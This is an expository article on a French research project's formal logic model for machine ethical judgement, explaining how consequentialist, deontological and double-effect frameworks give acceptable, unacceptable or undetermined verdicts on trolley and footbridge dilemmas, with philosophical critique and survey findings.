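# Formal models of ethical judgement for machines: acceptable, unacceptable and undetermined decisions

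## What it means for a machine to judge a decision

In machine ethics, computer scientists and philosophers study how to build machines that can act ethically without a person deciding each case. Many of the resulting systems are prototypes or proposals. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues found 48 systems with enough published detail to classify. Logical reasoning was the most common technique.

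Some researchers treat an ethical theory as a mathematical function that takes a decision and a description of the situation and returns a verdict of acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, researchers at ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, built a model of this kind. Their 2016 workshop paper, *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, defines three ethical theories as functions and applies them to two well-known dilemmas. Their *Embedded ethics* (2018) revises the definitions and works through a third dilemma, about a military drone, that the first paper only mentioned.

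Their work was part of ETHICAA (Ethics and Autonomous Agents), a French project that began in January 2014 and ran for 55 months. It received a public grant of 993,788 euros, according to *ETHICs and Autonomous Agents*, the project page of its funding agency, ANR. An agent here is whatever has to make the choice, usually a robot or a program. The project's members wanted agents that could handle ethical conflicts within one agent whose rules clash, between an agent and the principles of its system, between an agent and its human operator or user, or among several agents.

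### Why give a machine explicit judgement

Many machines don't need to make ethical judgements. An autopilot has to land its passengers safely, but its designers can achieve this with ordinary engineering, without putting ethics in the software. The philosopher James Moor called such a machine an implicit ethical agent. An explicit ethical agent, as Tolmeijer and colleagues explain the term, has moral premises in its program or its reasoning.

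Bonnemains and colleagues consider machines that cannot avoid choosing between options, even though any choice gives reason to regret the option not taken. A search and rescue robot has to pick which earthquake victims to help first. A driverless car in an unavoidable accident has to hit something or someone. A home-care robot has to weigh its user's privacy against the nursing the user needs.

A person often shares the decision with the machine. *Towards a framework to deal with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents* (Belloni, Berger and colleagues, 2014), the paper that launched ETHICAA, describes a drone that must crash after a failure. It can come down on an outpost where the operator's relatives are, or on a small village. The operator may choose the site, leave the choice to the machine, or overrule the machine afterwards. Here the machine might be more useful as an adviser than as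 a decider, setting out arguments for and against each site, including some from ethical theories the operator would not have considered. The ONERA model was a first step towards software that manages this sharing of authority, so explaining a judgement was as much a goal as reaching one.

Bonnemains and colleagues aim to compute a judgement that a human observer could regard as ethical reasoning. This aim leaves open what, if anything, the machine understands. *Éthique et agents autonomes* (2018), the closing white paper of the ETHICAA project, says outright that the machine will in no case be "moral" or "ethical". It describes a "value" in a program as a simplified, computable stand-in for what philosophers mean by the word, much like the emotions that a robot can simulate. Bonnemains and colleagues also distrust the claim, popular in some writing on military robots, that a machine could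 be more ethical than a person. The claim presupposes a single scale for ranking ethical considerations, and they doubt that real situations offer one.

It is unknown whether observers would accept the output as ethical reasoning. Tolmeijer and colleagues recorded how each system's makers had evaluated it, and entered "none" for this one. Even a faithful copy of human judgement might not satisfy people. Bonnemains and colleagues cite an experiment by Bertram Malle and others, who varied the actor in a moral dilemma and found that people's judgements depended on whether it was a human, a humanoid robot or a machine-like robot.

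### Writing the ethics down, or learning it

Researchers usually sort these systems by where the ethics comes from. In a top-down approach, people program the machine with a theory or a set of rules to apply. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples, typically human judgements. Hybrids combine the two. MedEthEx, a medical adviser from 2005, started from three duties (respect the patient's autonomy, do no harm, promote the patient's welfare) and learned from past cases which duty should take priority when they conflict. Most of the systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed were top-down, and a little under a quarter were hybrids.

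Written rules can conflict. For example, a motorway rule may require at least 80 km/h while a rule for black ice allows at most 30. Someone can rank those two, but Bonnemains and colleagues think that no ranking of norms will settle a real dilemma. A machine that learns from people instead may also learn their misconduct. ETHICAA chose to write the ethics down because a machine with explicit knowledge and explicit reasoning steps can give an operator both a decision and the arguments for it.

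Bonnemains and colleagues put their model in a fourth group, of systems that represent a personal ethics. Tolmeijer and colleagues thought this group overlapped with the other three. They classified the model as top-down with "configurable" ethics, meaning that the user chooses the ethical theory.

Learned approaches have advanced considerably since then. Delphi, a language model for moral questions, learned from 1.7 million human annotations, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026). General-purpose language models can now discuss classic dilemmas too. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports broadly convergent answers to five of them, typically emphasising fairness and minimising harm. It also warns that a model may describe itself in socially desirable terms. A written-out model still has an advantage here, because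 a reader can trace its verdict back to the premise that produced it. I would argue that this advantage is large for anybody who has to answer for the decision.

Language models may also take over some of the tedious work of the top-down approach. *Principles2Plan* (2025) describes a system in which a person and a language model together turn broad principles, such as beneficence, into something a robot's planning software can use. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard et al., 2026) extends the purely logical approach from physical acts to lies.

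### Dilemmas and three theories

Bonnemains and colleagues define an ethical dilemma as a situation with no satisfying decision, because whatever the agent does overrides some moral principle. The standard example is the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley is heading for five people working on the track. Moving a switch would send it down another track, where one person is working.

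ETHICAA later made the definition precise enough to compute. A decision is unsatisfying if it has at least one negative consequence or is bad in itself, as a lie may be even when it turns out well. A situation is a dilemma when every available decision is unsatisfying. So a machine that fails to detect a negative consequence can also fail to detect a dilemma, and two agents with different values may disagree about whether there is one. The ONERA model starts from a situation that somebody has already identified as a dilemma, so it does not cover detection.

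A consequentialist judges a decision only by its consequences. The best-known form of consequentialism is utilitarianism, under which the right decision does the most good or the least harm. The 2018 paper uses that name for what the 2016 paper called consequentialist ethics. A deontologist judges the decision itself by rules or duties, whatever the consequences. Tolmeijer and colleagues illustrate the difference with a woman who helps an elderly man when teenagers harass him on the subway. A consequentialist approves because the pain and humiliation she spares him outweigh the teenagers' lost amusement, while a deontologist approves because she fulfilled a duty to help people in distress.

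The doctrine of double effect combines elements of both. It permits an act with a good effect and a bad one if the act is not wrong in itself, the harm is neither the agent's end nor the means to the good effect, and the good is in proportion to the harm. For example, it may permit a pilot to bomb an arms factory knowing that the blast will kill some people next door. It does not permit killing the same people to frighten their government into surrender, because then their deaths are the means.

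The model does not include virtue ethics, the third major tradition in moral philosophy, which concerns the agent's character. In 2016 Bonnemains and colleagues thought it difficult to give a machine complex human properties such as bravery. In 2018 they added a more technical obstacle. One generous act does not make an agent generous, so judging virtue would require following the agent over time.

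### Facts, decisions and events

The model needs a description of the situation before it can judge a decision. The smallest part of this description is a fact, a variable whose possible values are opposites about the same item. For example, "five people alive" and "five people dead" are the two values of one fact about the same five people. Other facts might take the values gain and loss, or gain and no gain. A world state is a list of facts with their current values. At the start of the trolley problem, the world state is [five people alive, one person alive].

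Bonnemains and colleagues deliberately keep the list short. They include only facts whose values change because of the agent's decision, so they leave out the weather and the colour of the trolley. They concede that choosing the facts is itself a modelling problem.

A decision is the agent's choice to do something, or to do nothing and let the world evolve. An event is something that happens in the world and can change the facts. Two functions connect them:

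Event: decisions → events

Consequence: events × states → states

The first function maps a decision to the event that results from it. The second maps that event and the current state to a new state, called the effect. "Do nothing" leads to the event "the trolley hits five people", and the effect is [five people dead, one person alive]. "Move the switch" leads to "the trolley hits one person", and the effect is [five people alive, one person dead].

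Most earlier formal work was based on actions. Bonnemains and colleagues object that the world also changes on its own and through other agents, so actions alone are poorly suited to describing an agent that lets someone else act or decides not to intervene. If a model separates decisions from events, not intervening is a decision like any other, with its own event and effect, and the agent can be blamed for it under an ethical theory. This seems morally right. ETHICAA gives the example of an agent that chooses not to save a drowning child, where being able to change the outcome is enough to make the agent responsible.

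### What the verdicts mean

Each theory, once formalised, becomes what the authors call an ethical framework, with its own conditions for approving a decision. All the frameworks share one signature, meaning the same kinds of input and output:

Judgement: decisions × states → {⊤, ?, ⊥}

The state here is the initial one, before anybody has acted. The symbol ⊤ means the decision is acceptable because it violates none of the framework's principles. The symbol ⊥ means the decision is unacceptable because it violates at least one principle. The question mark means the decision is undetermined because it is unclear whether it violates any principle.

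An acceptable decision is not necessarily obligatory, and a framework may accept every option in a dilemma or reject every one. A decision can pass every test in a framework and still leave someone dead, so a situation with no satisfying decision can contain an acceptable one. The verdict is always relative to a framework. Three frameworks give three verdicts on the same decision, and the model leaves open how to combine them.

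"Undetermined" means that a framework cannot reach a definite verdict, not that the decision falls between acceptable and unacceptable. In the 2016 version, this could happen because the agent did not know whether a decision was good or bad in itself. The 2018 version requires every decision to be good, neutral or bad, so its deontological framework always reaches a definite verdict. The consequentialist framework can still fail to reach one when it cannot rank the outcomes. It also judges a decision by comparing it with the alternatives, which the signature does not show, so adding an option can change the verdict on an existing one.

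### What the model takes for granted

Bonnemains and colleagues assume that the agent knows every decision open to it and every effect of each. They admit that this is far from the real world, where some effects are uncertain or unexpected. The assumption lets them study disagreements between ethical theories without also having to account for what the agent doesn't know, but a rescue robot in a collapsed building would rarely know this much.

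The model defines good and bad from the agent's point of view. A decision is good if it meets the agent's moral values, and a fact is positive if it is beneficial for the agent. Read literally, the definition of a positive fact sounds selfish, though in the worked dilemmas the positive facts are mostly that people stay alive. A machine's designer largely supplies these labels. The model's functions work out what follows from the labels but cannot show that the labels are right. The model also has no way to represent intentions, so its treatment of the doctrine of double effect relies on the assumption that the agent never wishes for a negative fact.

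Finally, the authors assume that all human lives are equal. They call this a strong assumption and make it to avoid having to compare the value of lives. They contrast their approach with the Moral Machine, an MIT website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should spare and sorts the possible victims into young or old, athletic or obese, law-abiding or not. They think this sorting biases visitors' choices. However, equality alone does not establish that five lives outweigh one. For that, the consequentialist framework also needs a preference between outcomes, which the authors have to specify themselves.

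## The trolley at the switch: judging by consequences

The trolley at the switch is one of the simplest dilemmas a consequentialist can face, because the two outcomes differ only in who dies. In 2016, Bonnemains and colleagues worked through it in full.

### Writing the dilemma down

From the initial state [five alive, one alive], the two decisions lead to these results:

| Decision | Event | Resulting state | Positive facts | Negative facts |
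|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the switch | the trolley hits one person | [five alive, one dead] | {five alive} | {one dead} |
| Do nothing | the trolley hits five people | [five dead, one alive] | {one alive} | {five dead} |

Two functions, Positive and Negative, produce the last two columns. Given a resulting state, Positive returns the set of facts in it that are good from the agent's point of view, and Negative returns the set that are bad. A fact can't be in both sets, but it may be in neither. A positive fact doesn't have to be an improvement, so the single worker's staying alive counts as a positive fact of doing nothing, even though the worker was alive to begin with.

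The consequentialist framework compares only the resulting states and makes no further use of the event column, so its judgement would be the same if the single worker died in some other way.

### Preferring one set of facts to another

To compare the states, the agent needs preferences. Write A ≻ B when the agent prefers A to B. In the 2016 paper, A and B are sets of facts. In 2018 Bonnemains and colleagues started from single facts and extended the relation to sets afterwards, which changes nothing here because every set in the table has one member. They give the relation three properties:

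- It is asymmetric. Somebody who prefers peace to war cannot also prefer war to peace.
- It is transitive. Somebody who would rather be a superhero than a film actor, and a film actor than a famous singer, would rather be a superhero than a famous singer.
- It is irreflexive. Nobody prefers a fact to itself.

A relation with these properties is a strict order. "Taller than" is a strict order, while "at least as tall as" is not, because everybody is at least as tall as themselves. A strict order does not have to rank every pair.

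These properties keep the preferences coherent but do not determine what they are. Bonnemains and colleagues describe the preferences as subjective and dependent on context. Someone might accept a sore foot to break the fall of a crystal glass but refuse to cut a finger to get a ring back. So a designer cannot write one list of preferences and use it in every context.

For the trolley, the authors simply count lives:

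{five alive} ≻ {one alive}

{one dead} ≻ {five dead}

In 2018 they conceded that, in a variant of this case, such a ranking might change if we knew more about who the people were. This is hard to reconcile with their assumption that all lives are equal.

### The two tests

Suppose decision d₁ leads to state s₁ and decision d₂ leads to state s₂. Then d₁ is better than d₂ if it passes two tests:

Better good: Positive(s₁) ≻ Positive(s₂)

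Lesser evil: Negative(s₁) ≻ Negative(s₂)

If one decision passes both tests against the other, it is acceptable and the other is unacceptable. If neither decision does, both are undetermined.

Moving the switch passes the first test because five people alive is preferable to one, and the second because one death is preferable to five. So moving the switch is acceptable (⊤) and doing nothing is unacceptable (⊥).

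Both tests give the same answer in this case when we count lives, because whoever lives in one outcome dies in the other. The tests can disagree only when the goods of one outcome do not match the harms of the other.

The full set of verdicts for the switch in the 2016 paper is:

| Decision | Consequentialist | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the switch | ⊤ | ⊤ | ⊤ |
| Do nothing | ⊥ | ⊤ | ⊥ |

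The deontological framework accepts both decisions because the authors labelled both as neutral in themselves. The doctrine of double effect applies its own tests but gives the same results as the consequentialist framework. Since all three frameworks accept moving the switch and only one accepts doing nothing, any sensible way of combining them would have the machine move the switch.

### Where "undetermined" comes from

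One option can do both more good and more harm than another. Suppose a medical robot must choose between two drugs for a ward. The strong drug will cure ten patients and make two others ill, while the mild drug will cure six and make one other ill. Here a missed cure is "no gain", which counts as neither positive nor negative. The strong drug passes the "better good" test but fails "lesser evil", and the mild drug fails the first and passes the second, so both are undetermined.

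A classic utilitarian would go on to subtract the total bad from the total good for each option and compare the net amounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines act consequentialism this way. If a cure is as good as an illness is bad, the strong drug wins by eight to five. The ONERA model's framework was called "utilitarian" in 2018, but it cannot do this subtraction because its preferences rank facts without measuring how much better one is than another. This makes the framework cautious, which may suit a machine whose designers cannot put numbers on harms.

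Dropping the first test would favour the mild drug. The result would resemble negative utilitarianism, the view that only harms matter. A standard objection to that view is that it seems to require a government to painlessly kill everyone it can, since dead people feel no pain. With both tests in place, such a policy cannot be acceptable under the framework if being alive counts as a positive fact.

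A decision can also be undetermined because the agent cannot rank two facts. In *Reason and Justice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2016) imagines a man called Ashraf who can prevent one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anybody, and the other would kill a thousand people somewhere else. Sen thinks Ashraf could reason as carefully as possible and still conclude that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. If we put Ashraf's preferences into the ONERA model, both options fail both tests and come out as "?".

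Ashraf cannot decide because he has no ranking of the options. Sen rejects the idea that the problem is the lack of a common unit for lives and monuments, since somebody who loves bananas and hates apples can choose between them without measuring both on one scale. *Ethics2vec* (2025) treats the missing scale as the main obstacle for automatic agents, for instance when an action affects both health and economic well-being. It takes up the weighted sum, a standard method for decisions with several criteria. A weighted sum always produces a ranking, so it would remove this kind of "?". However, somebody has to choose the weights, and people who disagree about Nineveh will probably disagree about the weights too.

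An exact tie gives the same verdict. If there is one person on each track, the agent prefers neither survivor and neither death, because all lives are equal. Both tests therefore fail in both directions, and both decisions are undetermined. The same happens with a hundred people on each track.

Ordinary utilitarians handle ties differently. Ben Eggleston's *Act utilitarianism* (2014) defines a right act as one that results in "at least as much" overall well-being as any other available act. If two acts tie for first place, both are right and neither is obligatory. So with one person on each track, the agent may move the switch or leave it. Douglas Portmore's *Consequentialism* describes a traditional form of the theory on which an act is permissible if no alternative has a better outcome. This permits tied options and options that nobody can rank, so Ashraf may prevent either attack.

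These answers depend on small differences in wording. Under the Stanford Encyclopedia's definition, a right act must produce more net good than any alternative. On a strict reading, neither of two tied acts would be right. The ONERA model's ≻ is similarly strict, but a tie in that model is "undetermined" instead of "wrong".

"Undetermined" seems a poor description of a tie. In this model it should mean that we cannot tell whether the decision violates a principle, but the agent in a tie may know everything relevant, including that the two outcomes are equally bad. An operator who sees two question marks cannot tell whether the options are equal or the machine cannot compare them, and might reasonably want to respond differently in each case. Tossing a coin seems fine for a tie, but with Nineveh the operator may want to think about which loss they could defend.

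Philosophers can tell the two apart with the small improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains it with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. So the careers are not equal either.

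The same test applies to trolley cases. If there are a hundred people on each track, adding one person to either track is enough to decide between them. If the second attack would kill 1,001 people instead of a thousand, Ashraf probably still can't decide. Not everybody accepts the argument. Some philosophers think such options have a ranking that we don't know, and others think "better" is vague in these cases.

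A designer could record the difference by replacing ≻ with a relation that means "at least as good as". The relation would hold in both directions between equal options and in neither direction between unranked ones. The framework could then accept both options in a tie and keep "undetermined" for Ashraf. It would still not distinguish, as Sen does, between a gap in the ranking that remains after all the reasoning is done and one that more information or thought might close. A rescue robot's operator would want to know whether waiting for another sensor reading could help.

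### Adding a third option

When there are more than two decisions, a decision is acceptable only if it is better than every other one. It is unacceptable if any other decision is better than it. Any decision that meets neither condition is undetermined.

Suppose the trolley can turn onto a left or a right side track, with one worker on each, while five people are still on the main track. The sets now contain several facts, so we assume the agent ranks the sets by counting lives.

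| Decision | People alive | People dead | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 5 | ⊥ |
| Send the trolley left | 6 | 1 | ? |
| Send the trolley right | 6 | 1 | ? |

On both tests, sending the trolley left or right is better than doing nothing, so doing nothing is unacceptable. But left and right tie, so neither is better than every other decision, and both are undetermined.

If the right-hand track is closed, the agent faces the original dilemma, and sending the trolley left is acceptable. If the track reopens, the same decision becomes undetermined, which is odd because it still leads to the same single death. A utilitarian would say that the decision is right in both cases and changes only from obligatory to optional.

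Bonnemains and colleagues say that when no decision beats all the others, the framework cannot determine an acceptable solution. The verdicts still contain enough information to act on. Sen calls an option "maximal" if no available option is better, and argues that choosing any maximal option is reasonable. His example is Buridan's ass, the donkey in the old story that starved because it could not work out which of two haystacks was better, when it should have gone to either one.

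In the ONERA model, the maximal options are exactly those not judged unacceptable (⊥). A machine could therefore follow the rule "never choose an unacceptable option", and here it would send the trolley left or right. If the preferences between sets are transitive and the list of options is finite, this rule always leaves at least one option. An agent that starts with any option and keeps moving to a better one can never return to an earlier one, so it must eventually stop at an option that no other option beats.

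This rule is close to Portmore's account of permissibility, and it seems a more useful way to read the verdicts than treating every "?" as a failure. It also rules out hesitating at the switch, because doing nothing is unacceptable under the framework.

### Which consequences, for whom, and how far ahead

The model's Consequence function returns the state immediately after the event. A perfect consequentialist would also consider the consequences of that state, then the consequences of those, and so on. Bonnemains and colleagues accept that no agent could do this, so their agent considers only the facts once the trolley has hit somebody. It ignores later consequences, such as the families' grief and the trial of whoever moved the switch.

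The authors also limit which people count. Under their closed-world assumption, the agent ignores whatever is missing from the description. They consider consequences only for the agent and for the people and goods that the dilemma concerns, and somebody has to decide which people and goods those are. Utilitarian theory has no such limit, and Eggleston explains that it counts the well-being of every being, in any place and at any time. On this view, the exact moral value of acts from more than two thousand years ago is still changing, because Plato's dialogues still please or annoy students.

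When critics object that nobody can calculate all the consequences of an act, utilitarians usually reply that they offer their principle as a criterion of what makes acts right, not as a procedure to follow before every decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to golf, where the laws of physics govern the ball's flight but a golfer need not calculate forces before a shot. The reply is of little use to the designer of a judgement function, who wants a machine to compute verdicts before it acts. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) states that an agent that follows consequentialism has to predict the future, so it needs some way of reasoning about causes.

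When a prediction is wrong, it matters whether a decision is judged by its actual or its foreseeable consequences. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, Alice buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager, who dies when the bus has a freak accident. Alice acted wrongly if actual consequences decide, but not if foreseeable ones do. The ONERA researchers avoid this choice in their model by assuming that the agent knows every effect of every decision, so the foreseen and actual consequences are the same. They lean towards foresight when they discuss responsibility, however, because they think an agent can hardly be responsible for a fact it couldn't predict.

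One way to limit the calculation is to count only proximate consequences, leaving out effects that depend on a later coincidence or on another person's free choice. Suppose I give a friend steak knives, and she later stabs her husband with one. Her decision comes between my gift and his death, so his death would not count against the gift. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this idea as promising but apparently undeveloped. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a version of the idea in a written constitution for a consequentialist AI agent. The constitution permits the agent to consider only proximate consequences when remote effects dilute its responsibility. It also lists actual, foreseeable, intended and probable consequences as things that rightness may depend on, without choosing between them.

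A limit like this hardly matters at the switch, because the deaths follow within seconds and nobody else has a choice to make. It would matter much more for a machine that gives out medicines or information, where most of the serious harm comes later and through other people's decisions.

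## The man on the footbridge: judging the act and the use of harm as a means

In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley is again heading for five people, but there is no side track. The agent stands on a bridge over the track, next to a man heavy enough to stop the trolley. Pushing him off would kill him and save the five.

Bonnemains and colleagues hardly change the encoding. They replace the lone worker with the man on the bridge, so the initial state is [five alive, man alive]:

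| Decision | Event | Resulting state | Positive facts | Negative facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | the trolley hits the man | [five alive, man dead] | {five alive} | {man dead} |
| Do nothing | the trolley hits five people | [five dead, man alive] | {man alive} | {five dead} |

Apart from the names, this table is the same as the one for the switch, so the consequentialist verdicts are also the same. Pushing is acceptable (⊤) and doing nothing is unacceptable (⊥). The push appears only in the name of the decision. A framework that treats the two dilemmas differently needs information that isn't in the facts.

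### Good, neutral and bad decisions

The deontological framework gets this information from a label on each decision. A function returns the decision's nature:

DecisionNature: decisions → {good, neutral, bad}

The natures have an order, bad < neutral < good, and the verdict depends only on whether the decision falls below neutral:

DecisionNature(d) ≥ neutral ⇒ Judgement(d, i) = ⊤

DecisionNature(d) < neutral ⇒ Judgement(d, i) = ⊥

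The initial state i does not affect the result. Pushing the man is labelled bad and doing nothing is labelled neutral, so pushing is unacceptable and doing nothing is acceptable.

The fourth nature in the 2016 version, "undetermined", stood outside the order and gave the verdict "?". Bonnemains and colleagues dropped it in 2018, although they concede in the same paper that judging the nature of some decisions may be impossible. They ask, for instance, whether an agent that sees one person lie to another does something bad by not reacting. The 2016 version seems better on this point because a designer who didn't know could say so, and the operator would see a question mark. The designer now has to pick a label, and a guess looks the same as a well-founded verdict.

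Neither version explains where the natures come from. The 2016 paper explicitly leaves out how the function works, and the 2018 paper raises the question of why killing is bad without answering it. Part of the difficulty is that judgements depend on context. As the authors note, people would probably judge reporting a criminal differently from reporting someone in 1945. But the function's only input is the decision, so a designer has to write the context into the decision's name and label each variant separately. Some later models derive an act's wrongness from rules, whereas here it is an input.

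This gap matters in the footbridge case. Moving the switch and pushing the man each kill one person to save five, yet the model classes moving the switch as neutral and pushing as bad, with no reason given for the difference. Perhaps pushing is bad because it uses the man's death as a means. If so, the label already includes a test that the double effect framework applies separately, so the framework counts the same objection twice. Or perhaps pushing is bad because it is an assault, which the rest of the model leaves out.

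### The three rules of double effect

The double effect framework reuses these labels and adds two more tests. If decision d leads to state s, the rules are:

- Deontological rule: DecisionNature(d) ≥ neutral
- Collateral damage rule: for every fₙ in Negative(s), there is no fₚ in Positive(s) such that fₙ ⊢ Ffₚ
- Proportionality rule: Negative(s) ⊑ Positive(s)

The F in the collateral damage rule comes from linear temporal logic, a logic for statements about time, and Fq means that q will eventually be true. The expression p ⊢ Fq means that p eventually brings about q in all possible futures, as in the paper's example that buying candy leads to possessing candy. So the rule excludes any decision in which something bad is a way of getting something good.

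The model needs this extra relation because its Consequence function returns a whole state without showing which fact led to which. It is therefore stated separately that the man's death on the footbridge leads to the survival of the five, and that the worker's death at the switch does not, since the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty.

Harm counts as a means only if it causes the good outcome; it is not enough that the outcome follows the harm. In the switch case, the five survive in every future in which the trolley kills the worker, so a test based only on this pattern would also reject moving the switch. The papers give no procedure for distinguishing causes from regularities, so the designer has to specify the causes, though later models try to compute them.

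Proportionality compares the harm and the good within one outcome, while the consequentialist tests compare one outcome with another. A fact is proportional to another if it is less important or about equally important. Hitting somebody who is trying to kill you is proportional, but trying to kill somebody who hit you is not. The relation is transitive, and every fact is proportional to itself. Unlike a strict preference, it can hold in both directions when two facts are about equally important. So with one person on each track, double effect could accept both options, while the consequentialist framework leaves both undetermined.

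The authors assume that one man's death is proportional to the survival of five people, and that five deaths are not proportional to the survival of one man. Each set has only one member, so comparing the sets is the same as comparing the facts. The results are:

| Rule | Push the man | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | fails | passes |
| Collateral damage | fails | passes |
| Proportionality | passes | fails |

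Doing nothing passes the collateral damage rule because the five deaths do nothing to keep the man alive. Each decision still fails at least one rule, and the authors judge both unacceptable:

| Decision | Consequentialist | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | ⊤ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| Do nothing | ⊥ | ⊤ | ⊥ |

All three frameworks accepted the same decision at the switch, but on the footbridge each decision has one framework in its favour and two against. A measure used in 2016 defines the similarity of two frameworks as the share of decisions on which they give the same verdict. Over the two trolley dilemmas, double effect agrees with the consequentialist framework on three decisions out of four and with the deontological framework on two. The consequentialist and deontological frameworks agree on only one.

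### Can doing nothing be disproportionate?

An operator who consulted only the double effect framework would find both options classed as wrong and get no help in choosing. This is an odd result for a doctrine about actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a traditional version by Joseph Mangan on when a person "may licitly perform an action" with a good and a bad effect. The doctrine works as an exception to a general prohibition on causing death, and someone who stands still on the bridge doesn't need the exception. In traditional Catholic applications, the ban on killing an innocent person for a good end is absolute, so the doctrine requires refusing to push.

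*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) describes a tyrant who threatens to torture five people unless we torture one. Defenders of the doctrine can say that we may refuse, because we foresee the torture of the five but do not intend it. If we couldn't refuse, anyone could make it our duty to do something terrible by threatening something worse. Being allowed to refuse is one of the doctrine's main attractions, and the ONERA model loses it. Its rules make refusing unacceptable, because refusing leads to the torture of five people, which is out of proportion to sparing one.

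However, inaction should not be exempt altogether. If an agent lets a child drown to keep its clothes dry, a framework should be able to condemn this, and the proportionality rule does. This case differs from the footbridge because the agent can save the child without doing anything wrong, whereas the agent on the bridge can save the five only by breaking two rules.

One repair would be to apply proportionality to inaction only when another available decision passes all three rules. Refusing to push would then become acceptable, and letting the child drown would still be unacceptable. Doing nothing at the switch would also remain unacceptable, which is more debatable because the doctrine only permits a bystander to move the switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the bystander has no special duty to help the five.

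People generally judge killing as worse than letting die, so they do not treat the two failures on the bridge as equal. Cushman and Young (2011) provide evidence that people make this distinction mainly because they see the person who acts as more of a cause. The ONERA model removes the distinction by treating inaction as a decision like any other.

The double rejection also depends on a step that isn't in the formula. The formula gives the verdict ⊤ if a decision passes all three rules, but it gives no verdict if the decision fails one. In their overview of the frameworks, Bonnemains and colleagues say that a decision that fails a condition is "either unacceptable or undetermined", and for the footbridge they choose unacceptable, which fits their definition of that verdict. But a program that contained only the formula could never derive ⊥, so a programmer has to add a rule for failures.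 That rule could return ⊥ for an action and "?" for inaction, on the grounds that the doctrine doesn't cover inaction.

The formula covers only harm as a means, on the assumption that the agent never wants harm as an end. Even so, the model can reject some harmful acts without representing anybody's intentions. Foot compares merchants who knowingly sell poisonous cooking oil with gravediggers who sell the same oil to create orders for graves. The gravediggers fail the collateral damage rule because the deaths lead to the orders, and the merchants fail the proportionality rule because their income doesn't justify the deaths. But if somebody moves the switch out of hatred for the worker on the side track, the model returns the same verdict as for somebody who wants to save the five. If a machine's designers wrote down its goals, they can check whether the assumption holds. To judge people,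 a model would have to represent intentions, as some later models do.

### From self-defence to the trolley

The doctrine is usually traced to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the 13th century that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if they intend to save their own life, not to kill, and use no more force than necessary. Catholic manuals of moral theology later turned this into a list of general conditions, and Kaczor (1998), in *Double-Effect Reasoning from Jean Pierre Gury to Peter Knauer*, argues that the character of the reasoning changed in the process. Foot tested the doctrine on the driver of a runaway tram, who can steer towards five men or towards one. She compared the driver with a judge who can prevent a deadly riot only by framing and executing an innocent person. If the one man on the track escaped, the driver would still save the five, but the judge needs the victim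 to die. Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed the versions with a bystander at a switch and a man on a footbridge.

A major objection, which philosophers call the problem of closeness, is that it is hard to say what counts as a means. The agent on the footbridge needs the man's body to stop the trolley but does not need him to die. The plan would still work if he survived, so one could argue that his death is only a side effect. Foot shows how ridiculous this can get with a story about cave explorers trapped by rising water behind a fat man who is stuck in the exit. They have dynamite, and they might claim that they don't want to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. She thought that defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse but would struggle to say how close a harm must be to the means to count as part of it.

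The ONERA model has the same problem. In 2016 Bonnemains and colleagues justified the entry "man dead ⊢ F five alive" by saying that the five are alive because the man is pushed. The push does save them, but it doesn't follow that his death does. If he had died of a heart attack on the bridge, the trolley would not have stopped.

Warren Quinn's reply, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is to ask whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something that serves the agent's purpose and harms the victim as a result, rather than whether the harm itself is useful. The man on the bridge is involved in this way, unlike the worker on the side track. A designer could approximate this test in the ONERA model by adding a negative fact, "man struck by the trolley", which does lead to the survival of the five. But Quinn's principle demands a larger benefit when the agent uses somebody,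 rather than forbidding it outright, and the model's three pass-or-fail rules cannot express that.

Chappell (2013) replies differently in *What have I done?*, arguing that our ordinary shared understanding of an action settles what somebody intends in doing it. Nobody would ordinarily say that blowing a man to pieces is something other than killing him. This is a sensible answer for people, but it is little help to a programmer, because the machine would need that understanding too.

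Foot herself came to think that the distinction between means and side effects plays only a minor role. Suppose a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the process releases deadly fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. His death does not help save the five, so it is a side effect, yet making the gas still seems wrong. The ONERA model would encode this case exactly like the switch, so making the gas would be acceptable under double effect unless the designer labelled it as bad.

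Foot proposes instead that our duty not to injure people is stricter than our duty to help them. The tram driver will injure somebody either way and should injure as few people as possible, whereas the hospital would injure one patient in order to help others. This accounts well for the gas and footbridge cases. It fits the bystander at the switch less well, because the bystander would not injure the five by doing nothing. Thomson eventually concluded that the bystander should not move the switch.

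### How people judge the switch and the push

The model has to convince human observers, so how people judge these cases matters. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed answers from 70,000 people, collected in ten languages on the Moral Machine website between June 2017 and March 2019. Each participant saw three dilemmas in random order, with pictures and a short text, and answered "What should the man in blue do?" The dilemmas were the switch, the footbridge and the "loop", in which the side track curves back towards the five people, so the trolley would still kill them if hitting the one person on the loop didn't stop it.

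| Dilemma | Does hitting the one person stop the trolley? | Does the agent use physical force on that person? | Chose to sacrifice one (average of countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | no | no | 81% |
| Loop | yes | no | 72% |
| Footbridge | yes | yes | 51% |

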